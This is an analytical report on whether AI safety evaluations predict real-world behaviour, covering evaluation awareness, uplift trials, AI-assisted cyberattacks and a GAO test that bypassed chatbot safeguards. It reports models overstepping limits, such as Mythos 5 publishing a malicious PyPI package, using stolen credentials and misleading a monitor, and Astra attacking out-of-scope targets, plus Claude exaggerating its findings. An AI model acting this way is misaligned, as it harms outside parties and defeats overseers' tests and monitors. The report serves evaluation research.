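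Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents elaborate scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour, ranks 11 of these models in almost the same order. The researchers don't know which of two explanations is right. Everyday conversations may reveal something about how a model acts when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday faults, such as sloppy answers and badly judged refusals, which would make them less informative about serious danger than they appear.

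### Languages and places that tests neglect

A test includes only what its writers thought of, so it can miss languages that appear in a random sample of traffic. Gaikwad (2026) argues in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that the writers of standard safety benchmarks mostly work in English and have American and British law in mind. Every benchmark has a threat model, which is a list of the harms, attacks and settings it covers. An automated attacker can search that list faster than any person, but it cannot detect missing entries.

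Gaikwad compares this to pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin. Their makers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people. In 2020, researchers found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. The calibration was sound for the people it covered, but it didn't show how accurate the devices would be for anyone else.

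Gaikwad took 75 harmful requests from the public benchmark HarmBench, machine-translated them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and sent them to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. In English, none of the 75 drew an unsafe response. In the other languages, 35 of 375 did (9.3%), with between five and eight in each language. Gaikwad gives a p-value of 0.0013, but that treats the 375 as separate requests when they are the same 75 in five translations. Comparing English with one language at a time gives p-values between about 0.003 and 0.03, so there is still good evidence of a difference. The rates for individual languages are less certain, because a small AI classifier labelled the responses and no native speaker checked them.

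The experiment supports only part of the argument, because all the requests came from an English benchmark. It shows that familiar harms get through more easily in other languages, but not that the list is missing harms, such as a rumour that could start a riot in one region and mean nothing elsewhere. Gaikwad also cites a method that found up to 195% more safety failures outside English, but it compared long non-English conversations with single English messages, so length may account for some of the difference.

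Anyone who applies an English result to everyone should have to show that it holds in other languages. The reliance on English isn't limited to academic benchmarks, since Anthropic runs its harder refusal tests only in English. Companies can fix problems after release, but Gaikwad points out that databases of AI incidents rely mostly on English-language news, so the people who could fix a problem are less likely to hear about it when it harms a Yoruba speaker. Deployment simulation would help a little. If one conversation in 1,000 is in a given language, a million replayed conversations would include about 1,000 in that language, enough to catch common failures if the grader understands it well.

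### Models that recognise tests

Even a test with the right conversations can mislead if the model can detect that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. For every kind of traditional test, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying the model out or asking for help with schoolwork.

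A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted. In tests of alignment, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the test, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Its reasoning never mentioned this in tests of ability, although the detector had recognised nearly all of them as tests. On these measures, simulated deployments stayed within a factor of 2.6 of real use, which is the strongest argument for replaying real conversations. Test writers can also avoid giveaways such as "solution.py". Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built simulated tasks inside an AI company that four models could not reliably distinguish from real coding work.

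Astra mentions being tested far more often than GPT-5.2 did. The OpenAI system card reports that Apollo Research, the outside group that looked for deception, found such mentions in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's samples at the high setting. These mentions were one of Apollo's reasons for giving little weight to Astra's low rates of misbehaviour. The news site Transformer adds that Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models, so it may be aware of tests more often than its written reasoning shows.

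Replaying real conversations didn't eliminate test awareness in Astra. In the simulation with employees' coding tasks, its reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI dropped every task on which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is somewhat reassuring, but dropping those tasks can't account for awareness that a model doesn't express in its reasoning.

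*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises conflicting experiments on how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. One group added thoughts about being tested to the reasoning of several open models and saw little effect on benchmark behaviour. Another found that such thoughts made Kimi K2.5 refuse more, and a third found that they made models less likely to act covertly. Researchers have also made models score as safer by training them on documents about how tests work, without the models mentioning a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compares six ways of measuring awareness in open models and finds that the measures correlate only weakly. Apollo's 50.6% is therefore a good reason to distrust a low misbehaviour rate, but nobody can use it to calculate what the rate would have been without awareness.

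For misuse, a model's awareness of being tested may be a smaller problem. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from another developer, compares the model's remarks about testing in safety tests with those in real use. They were similar except in the jailbreak tests, where the model sometimes said that the user was attempting a jailbreak. Beam's developers think this may be a good thing, which is reasonable because real attackers also send jailbreaks, and a model that is suspicious of them in a test will probably be suspicious of them in use. Plainly worded harmful requests are more worrying, because a model that refuses one because it looks like a benchmark question might comply when a real user makes the same request during ordinary work.

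### When awareness exaggerates the danger

A model may also behave worse in a test because it thinks nobody can get hurt. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised this possibility about its own results. In some of the simulated runs in which Astra attacked targets outside its task, it invented identities and made useful contributions to a software project to win the developers' trust, so that it could slip in malicious code. But it also sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. AISI cautioned that if Astra attacks only targets it correctly believes to be fake, the results are much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones.

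The institute continued testing Astra after its release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published at the end of September, reports that Astra, with its cybersecurity classifiers turned off, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Astra's rate was 29.2% (Constantin, 2026), more than double the 12% in the system card. The technical report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), says the institute had made the simulation more realistic, partly by giving the AI model that ran it more chances to go back and correct its mistakes. If Astra attacked only because it recognised the simulation, a more realistic one should have lowered the rate. The increase is only a hint that Astra had other reasons to attack, because the institute may have changed other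 things as well.

These results also rank Astra and Sol in the opposite order from OpenAI's decoy test, in which only Sol attacked the decoy. Both tests measure whether a model stuck on a hard hacking task will attack something it should leave alone. If two such similar tests give different results about which model is safer, neither can reliably predict behaviour outside the tests.

Real incidents are another reason not to dismiss the UK results. Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told there was no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test and left access on. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's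 database. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation.

At first, Anthropic largely accepted that reasoning. It then reran the model from midway points in the transcript, edited to make it clearer that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged more readily that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model were much more likely to judge that the systems were real when shown single pieces of the evidence without the surrounding context. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it finish the task. That reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's newer monitors, which accepted that no real harm was taking place.

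AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took sustained action against real people and organisations during a routine AISI test with open internet access. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) discusses the model's reasons for believing that a real software maintainer was fictional. One reason was that the computer's clock showed 2026, which Mythos 5 took for an invented future date, although the incident did happen in July 2026.

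None of this proves that Astra would attack a real target, but "the model thought it was a simulation" is a weak excuse because a model can be wrong about that. When Anthropic recreated the PyPI case in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The two newer models did so only after stating that the setting was simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic is cautious about applying the 30% figure to the real world. It admits that its pre-release testing gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and it calls building alignment tests that represent real use an open problem.

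These were all cases of misbehaviour, since nobody had asked the models to attack outsiders. But a model whose own reasoning leads it to treat a real target as fake may also do so when a user claims the target is fake. An attacker can describe a real target as a training exercise, and a company can test before release whether a model accepts that description.

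## Whether a model's measured abilities become real harm

A model can behave after release exactly as it did in testing and still add little harm. Someone who gets good advice on growing a virus still has to grow it, and a criminal who gets a working exploit from a model might have bought a similar one on a forum. Premise 3 of the argument for release is that the abilities companies measure show how much harm a model could add. To check this, researchers have to find out what people manage to do with a model that they couldn't do without it.

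### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, divide the evidence about a possible misuse into three stages. Plausibility is whether a system can do the harmful thing, and red-teamers usually show this by getting it to do so once. Performance is how well, how reliably and how cheaply the system does it compared with other tools. Observed use is whether people actually misuse the system in that way, which companies' monitoring teams, journalists and the people who maintain incident databases try to establish.

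In a 2023 exercise, students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four pathogens that might cause a pandemic and give instructions for making them, and policymakers took notice. But nobody compared the chatbot with a search engine, so the exercise couldn't show that the chatbot had made the students any more dangerous. Later studies that made this comparison had mixed results.

Good evidence about how well a model performs a task can also fail to show whether people use it for that task. Goldstein and Sastry describe a field experiment in which researchers sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by AI. The legislators' offices answered the AI letters only a few percent less often. A model would evidently be useful for faking public opinion, but the experiment doesn't show whether anyone is using one for that.

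Attackers may also want something that nobody tested. In the 1980s, US government analysts worried that publishing encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide. A company today might carefully measure whether its model can design a chemical weapon, while a terrorist group uses the model to plan the timing and communications of an ordinary attack.

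### How an uplift trial works

Researchers measure uplift, the advantage a model gives someone over the other means available, much as doctors test a drug. They recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about and randomly split them into two groups. Both groups attempt the same task, ideally a harmless stand-in for the dangerous one, with the same resources, except that the control group doesn't get the model. Someone then scores the results without knowing which group each came from.

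If 20% of the group using the model succeed and 10% of the control group do, the model has doubled the success rate and added ten percentage points. The percentage-point increase matters more for estimating harm, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the number of extra successes. Going from one in a million to two in a million also doubles an attacker's chance of success, but a thousand attackers would still almost certainly all fail. If the model raised the chance from 10% to 15%, the same thousand attackers would have about 50 more successes. Neither measure includes people who would try only because they had the model, and a trial can't easily count them because the researchers choose who takes part.

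The result also depends on which tools the control group may use. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic measures uplift relative to the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. This is a sensible way to measure how much danger AI has added in total. A company deciding whether to release another model might prefer to compare it with the models people already have, and would usually find less uplift that way. Either comparison is fair if the company says which one it made.

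### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which ran in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a type that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Participants got goals but no instructions, and had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

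The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had taken a four-hour class on using AI before being assigned to a group. The researchers registered their main measure of success in advance, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the study and had a representative on the advisory board, but it had no authority over the design. The blinding would also have made it hard for a funder to influence the result.

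Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without. In the table of main results, a ratio above 1 means the group with AI did better.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks (main measure) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Kept cells alive, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | p = 0.059 |
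| Kept cells alive, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | p = 0.025 |
| All three core tasks, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.32 | 95% interval 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task of this kind, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

The main result, no significant difference, is inconclusive because it is compatible both with AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters and with AI more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small for such a hard set of tasks. It had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

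The other measures suggest a modest benefit. People with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The pooled estimates come from a statistical model of all five tasks, which gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps with a typical one. But the researchers chose this model after seeing how few people had finished. The better p-value for cell culture is also one of several comparisons, and it excludes people who dropped out or missed sessions. AI probably helped a little, but the evidence doesn't settle the question.

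The trial showed no sign that a 1.4-fold gain on each task compounds into a large gain over a whole project. Three such gains multiplied together would nearly triple the chance of success, but the estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.32, and the top of its range was below three.

The firmest finding is that experts greatly overestimated the AI group. In a survey before the results were known, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the people with AI, or about 21 people, would complete the core tasks, but only four did. They also overestimated the control group, predicting 12%, so part of their mistake was underestimating how hard laboratory work is for a beginner.

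### Weak models, or misleading tests?

One reading is that the tests of ability exaggerate the danger. The models in the trial included OpenAI's o3, whose biology scores rivalled those of human experts. If high scores meant equally large help for beginners, the difference between the groups should have been obvious. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because it is easier to learn what healthy cells look like from a video than from text. When assembling DNA, people with AI ordered their first materials sooner, but the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents, and they chose the right materials about as often as people without AI.

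Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and can spot a bad answer, but a beginner may not know what to ask or when the model is wrong. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people using AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. People who used AI more were not clearly more successful at cell culture.

The result may instead reflect the trial's models, which are now old, and its participants, who weren't much like attackers. GPT-5 arrived only two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived four days before it ended. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing culture is an obvious thing to show a model. The trial was harder than a real attack in that participants could not study the subject at home, as a determined attacker would. It was easier in that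 they had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to acquire dangerous material without being caught. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

Anthropic's trials with Mythos Preview several months later address part of this objection. The company recruited biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons and gave them 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical mistakes, any of which would make the procedure fail. The twelve people using Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these mistakes on average; Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. They did significantly better than a control group of six with only the internet, but even the best protocol contained two critical mistakes.

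The same model looked much more dangerous on benchmarks. It scored 57.4% on a virology test, more than twice the expert average, and passed Anthropic's threshold for notable ability on both long virology tasks. Another set of its results fell well short of the company's thresholds, although the abilities tested are supposed to be related. This gap supports the view that benchmarks exaggerate how much a model helps people, with evidence from a newer model and better-trained users.

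The evidence from Anthropic is still thin. People using Claude Opus 4.6 made 6.6 critical mistakes on average, compared with 5.6 in an earlier group using the older Opus 4.5. The newer model seems unlikely to have been less helpful, because the earlier group had four days rather than three to fit in their 16 hours, and with ten people in each group, a difference of one mistake could easily be chance. The trial also tested only writing, and Anthropic points out that even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out.

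In another Anthropic trial, ten PhD-level biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Outside experts judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Specialists, by contrast, could consistently come up with largely feasible scenarios. When more than a dozen experts tested the model themselves, the typical one thought it would save an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts compared it to consulting a knowledgeable specialist. Nobody gave it the top rating, which meant it provided insights that few experts in the world could. Several noticed that it seemed most helpful in the fields they knew least about, though one wondered whether they were failing to spot its mistakes there.

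These results suggest that the greater worry may be people who can already do the work and can tell good advice from bad, because they may gain more from a model than a novice does. But Hong and colleagues tested beginners in a laboratory, Anthropic tested trained people on paper, and neither tested trained people using a 2026 model in a laboratory. Until someone does, the small uplift in these trials is a poor reason to remove safeguards. The trials do give good reason to doubt that a virology score directly measures danger.

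### The rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks

Hacking doesn't require laboratory skill or living cells, so a model's ability can turn into harm much faster than in biology. Cybersecurity also has the strongest evidence of real misuse, though it took a while to appear. In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. In late September, Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers were releasing security fixes at record rates, but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. In early November, Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that experts still hadn't seen exploitation of flaws keep pace with their discovery.

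Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in a blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier statements, which concerned a wave of newly discovered flaws, whereas the NCSC found that attackers were exploiting old kinds of weakness. Evidence of the rise may also have taken two months to reach the people who collect it.

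*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model carry out many stages of a break-in by itself. Developers originally made these frameworks for red-teaming. The most prominent one, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. Attackers combine such frameworks with cheap open models, whose weights anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to commercial models.

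The NCSC said that the tools offered no new capability, but it also credited them with "an uplift in capability". These statements are consistent if uplift includes doing familiar tasks faster, more cheaply and without fatigue. In minutes, an AI agent can find an exposed access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen.

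The FBI described a similar pattern on December 5. Its notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted organisations around the world, including governments and law enforcement, since at least October. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current name for AI.) According to the notice, these attacks exploit several minor security mistakes in combination to gain control of a system. ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026) quotes an earlier FBI statement that Artex "significantly reduces the time required to chain attack techniques".

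Ability tests and the attacks involve different skills, which weakens the argument from those tests. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for its skill against well-protected software, while the attackers seen this autumn mostly needed patience and a cheap model. Martin's September article reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. A model far below the highest risk threshold can therefore do a lot of damage to badly protected targets.

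Still, the tests did give some warning, since companies had been reporting for some time that models were rapidly getting better at hacking. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judged it "highly likely" that AI would increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without changing their goals, which fits what happened. The tests fell short because a threshold for the hardest attacks is a poor measure of the threat from a large number of easy ones. A better test for this kind of harm would measure how many poorly defended networks a model can get into for $100, and how that number changes from one model to the next.

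### A spying campaign and the model behind it

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed what TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses* calls the first reported AI cyber espionage campaign. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in only for a handful of important decisions. The group had split the attack into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that it was doing defensive testing.

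Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, when its public models belonged to the Claude 4 family. The May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had concluded that the models did not have catastrophically dangerous cybersecurity abilities. The tests behind that conclusion were largely hacking challenges in which the model had to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's safety framework had no formal threshold for cybersecurity abilities at the time.

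The card's conclusion was arguably correct, because a few successful break-ins are not a catastrophe. But a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the models would be of little use to professional spies, which was wrong. The attackers relied mainly on ordinary open-source hacking tools and used Claude to run them quickly against many targets. A test of whether a model can solve a hard puzzle doesn't measure how much it helps an attacker by carrying out many routine steps.

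The case also contains some evidence for the opposite view. Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. The novices in the biology trial had a similar problem with wrong DNA sequences, but a hacker can find out in seconds whether a password works. This difference may be one reason AI has helped attackers more in cybersecurity than in biology.

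Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Security researchers complained at the time that Anthropic had not published the technical details they would need to confirm the account. Anthropic has reasons to publicise its vigilance, but it also had to admit that spies had used its product, so it is less likely to have invented or greatly exaggerated the case.

### Why misuse counts are a poor yardstick

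AI companies publish threat reports that describe the accounts they have banned and what those accounts were used for. In October 2025, for instance, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024 and that most attackers were adding AI to their old methods instead of gaining new ones. Such reports are good evidence that particular kinds of misuse exist, but not of how common they are, so it is hard to judge a company's tests by counting misuse after release.

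A company sees only what happens on its own systems. In November 2025, Google described malware that Russian hackers had used in Ukraine, which queried a language model for commands while it was running. The model was Chinese, with open weights, and hosted on Hugging Face, so its developer had no account to ban and no conversation to read. Traffic from resold access does pass through the developer's systems, but under the name of a reseller or of someone whose account was stolen. The NCSC says open models and resold access are the main drivers of the recent attacks, so threat reports from the big companies may be missing a large part of them.

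The attackers who get caught also differ from those who don't. Goldstein and Sastry warn that an analysis of detected cases will be biased if the undetected ones are systematically different. For example, one sign of an Artex attack, according to the FBI's notice, is that the software sometimes identifies itself with the word "artex" in its web traffic or file names. Any competent attacker would change such labels, so counts based on them will include too many careless attackers. The NCSC notes that today's frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, but expects that this may change if their makers begin to value stealth. Detected attacks could then fall while the total number of attacks rose.

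The most basic problem is that the counts of AI-assisted attacks come without a total number of attacks to compare them with. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the main US civilian cybersecurity agency has responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools, which could mean a tenth of its cases or most of them. A rise in AI-assisted attacks can also mean only that existing criminals have changed their tools. If there are 1,000 attacks every month and the share involving AI grows from 5% to 50%, AI-assisted attacks increase tenfold while the total stays the same.

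To tell whether AI has increased the number of attacks or only changed how criminals carry them out, one has to look at attacks of every kind. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, reports that some firms can't keep up with the number of incidents and blame AI, which suggests a real increase. But not all security companies agree, and a firm that sells protection has a financial interest in reporting a growing threat. AI has probably both increased the number of attacks and changed how they are carried out, but nobody has published figures good enough to show how large the increase is or how much of it is due to any one company's model.

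Better detection can also look like more misuse. If the number of malicious users stays the same, a company that catches 20% of them one year and 40% the next will ban twice as many. Goldstein and Sastry pointed out in 2024 that no third party verified whether AI companies catch the misuse they claim to look for. A company could let outsiders plant harmless accounts that imitate attackers and see how many its monitors find. If they found 30 of 100 planted accounts and 600 real ones in the same period, there would be about 2,000 malicious accounts in total, assuming real attackers are as easy to catch as imitation ones. Real attackers are probably harder to catch, so 2,000 would be closer to a minimum, but even a rough minimum would be more useful than a count of bans.

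## Whether safeguards that passed internal tests hold after release

Premise 4 of the argument for release is that safeguards that held in a company's tests will also hold against real users. A company can't easily check this itself, because it doesn't see the attacks it misses. An outsider can open an ordinary account and attack the product without warning anyone. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, did this in spring 2026.

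### Four chatbots and four attack plans

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in November, describes the test. Investigators selected the four most used chatbots at the time: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. After talking to experts, they chose two scenarios, a homemade bomb meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm, and randomly assigned two chatbots to each. Every chatbot produced a plan with a method and specific targets in less than 12 hours, and both bomb plans included an exact date and time. GAO has not revealed which chatbot wrote which plan.

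The safeguards triggered in all four cases, with responses that included refusing requests, removing information and suspending accounts. The investigators still got past them every time, using what GAO calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". According to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), one chatbot locked the investigators' account only after giving them the information. Another erased parts of a conversation about the grid, possibly by mistake. A late ban could still prompt a call to the police before anyone acts on the plan, but it doesn't keep the plan from the attacker.

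GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged the information sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. One expert was a bomb squad commander in a big-city fire department, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports mistakes in the plans, including roads in the wrong place and high walls that would have hidden the targets. An attacker who visited the site would notice a wall, so errors like these don't make a plan harmless. But GAO could check only the parts that were safe to check, and people may still fail to carry out a plan that experts find viable on paper, as the biology trials showed.

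### What the test leaves open

GAO tested each chatbot once, on one scenario, so its results can't be used to rank the four products or estimate how often any of them would fail. Kevin Walsh, who directed the work, said the safeguards had "failed" in "our single test of each of these companies", as quoted in The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (2026), an AI-written comparison of the news coverage. A single test could last up to 12 hours and include many messages, and a chatbot that refused 99 out of 100 could still fail.

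Four successes out of four give some information about the success rate. If the investigators had the same chance of success with every chatbot, and that chance were below about 47%, they would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding all four times. Skilled people with half a day to spare can therefore probably get past these products' safeguards fairly often. The result doesn't show whether ordinary users could. GAO says the time needed depends on the user's experience, and many people may give up at the first refusal.

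An earlier outside test came closer to measuring what unskilled users get. Testers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as teenagers planning violent attacks, and Android Authority reported in March 2026 that eight of ten chatbots were typically willing to help, while Claude and Snapchat's My AI generally refused. Several companies disputed the findings or pointed to later updates, according to SOFX, a news site. GAO still got an attack plan out of Claude within weeks or months. The two results are compatible, because safeguards that stop someone who simply asks may not stop someone who persists. They also suggest that GAO may have used more skill than some of the other chatbots required.

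There are also real cases of misuse, but they provide little evidence about safeguards. SOFX cites Finnish court records showing that a 16-year-old used ChatGPT for nearly four months to research a stabbing before he injured three classmates in May 2025. This doesn't establish how much ChatGPT helped him or whether any safeguard detected his research.

The companies' best objection is that GAO had no control group using a search engine. GAO concedes that the information "wasn't new" but says the chatbots turned it into plans within hours instead of "weeks or months". Nobody in the test tried to write the same plans from a web search, so "weeks or months" is an estimate. It may be right, since putting scattered facts together is a large part of planning. GAO could have checked it fairly cheaply by giving a second team the same scenarios, 12 hours and a search engine, then asking the experts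 to judge all the plans without knowing which team wrote them. Without that comparison, the test provides little evidence of how much danger results from beating the safeguards, though it is good evidence that they can be beaten.

GAO printed the companies' written replies in its report. According to Mascaro, Anthropic accepted that a persistent tester who lies about the reason for a request can extract harmful material. Anthropic said it took the finding seriously but could not verify the results. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with companies that asked, so perhaps Anthropic lacked the detail needed to reproduce the results. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI welcomed the chance to respond to the findings and to "the work that remains". SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release.

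SpaceXAI also objected that GAO had used a paid US account, which it said has a "lower risk profile" and different moderation rules. The typical subscriber is presumably less likely to be a criminal than the typical anonymous visitor, but this is a weak defence of the safeguards because an attacker can also buy a subscription.

### Why "no universal jailbreak" can also be true

When Anthropic released Fable 5, it said that outside red-teaming and a 1,000-hour bug bounty (a standing offer to pay outsiders for weaknesses they find) had found no universal jailbreak. GAO's report doesn't refute that statement. GAO was probably attacking an older Claude model. Also, the extra classifiers Anthropic built for Fable screen for dangerous biology and cybersecurity, whereas GAO asked about a bomb in a car, a drone and firearms.

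Even a successful attack on Fable 5 itself could have left Anthropic's statement true, because an attack can succeed without being a universal jailbreak, which is one method that unlocks most or all of the forbidden requests in some field. If a skilled person could get any one of 100 dangerous questions answered in six hours, but each question needed a different approach, a bounty that pays only for a single method covering all 100 would go unclaimed, even though an investigator who needed one answer could get it the same day.

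Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes outside tests in which the safeguards held and others in which they failed. Two testing firms, 10a Labs and ALICE, failed to break them. A third, Trajectory Labs, succeeded on individual tasks but found nothing that carried over to others. The UK's AI Security Institute needed a few hours to get Mythos 5 to answer a single offensive hacking request and two days to extend this to long tasks in which the model worked as an agent. The institute had completely broken the safeguards of earlier models within hours, so two days is a real improvement, though it is still little time for a capable team.

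Companies have good reason to look for universal jailbreaks. Once someone posts one on a forum, thousands of unskilled people can use it. It would also serve an attacker who needs help many times, as OpenAI thinks anyone trying to make a known pathogen would. Failing to find one therefore supports premise 4 fairly well for biology, but much less for harms that take a single conversation, as GAO's plans nearly did.

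The size of the bounty matters as well. Ten thousand users spending an hour each on the day of release could put in ten times as much effort as a 1,000-hour bounty. If experts find one universal jailbreak per 5,000 hours of effort, a 1,000-hour bounty will find none about four times in five. Bounties also attract people who want the reward and are willing to report what they find, while a criminal with a working method may well prefer to keep it. Because the organiser decides what qualifies, "none found" means that none met the organiser's definition, as with the four organisations that found no qualifying jailbreak in Astra.

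### What changes after release

In December 2025, months before the covert test, GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) warned that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse and that safeguards need continuous development. Even if a company measured its safeguards perfectly on the day of release, the results could be out of date by the following month, because attackers, products and the safeguards themselves keep changing.

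One person may need weeks to find an attack that others can then copy in seconds, and a test written before release can include only the methods the testers knew about or could invent. GAO's result is uncomfortable because the investigators didn't need anything new. They describe their techniques as common, so the companies presumably had the chance to defend against them. OpenAI's finding that old jailbreaks no longer worked on Astra is more reassuring, but it concerns a later model and mostly a different kind of request.

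The company also adds features after release. Wang and colleagues point out that a chatbot's memory, which carries information from one conversation to the next, may have weaknesses that no test of single messages can reveal. Tools add other weaknesses. For example, an agent may reasonably be allowed to save a sensitive image on the user's computer and to send email, but cause harm by emailing the image to the wrong person. If a company connects a model to an email account after testing it, the measured refusal rate still accurately describes the model, but customers are using a different product from the one tested.

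Companies also loosen safeguards, often for good reasons. A classifier typically scores each request, and the company blocks those that score above a cut-off. In an invented example, a million requests include 100 harmful ones. With a strict cut-off, the classifier catches 95 of these and wrongly blocks 50,000 harmless requests. Thousands of customers complain, so the company relaxes the cut-off until it blocks only 10,000 harmless requests, and the classifier now catches 85 of the harmful ones. Three times as many harmful requests get through, but most users notice only that the product has improved. Fable 5's classifiers intervened in roughly 5% of ordinary use at launch, and users similarly pressed Anthropic to make them more precise. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of mistake at once, but moving the cut-off reduces one kind while increasing the other.

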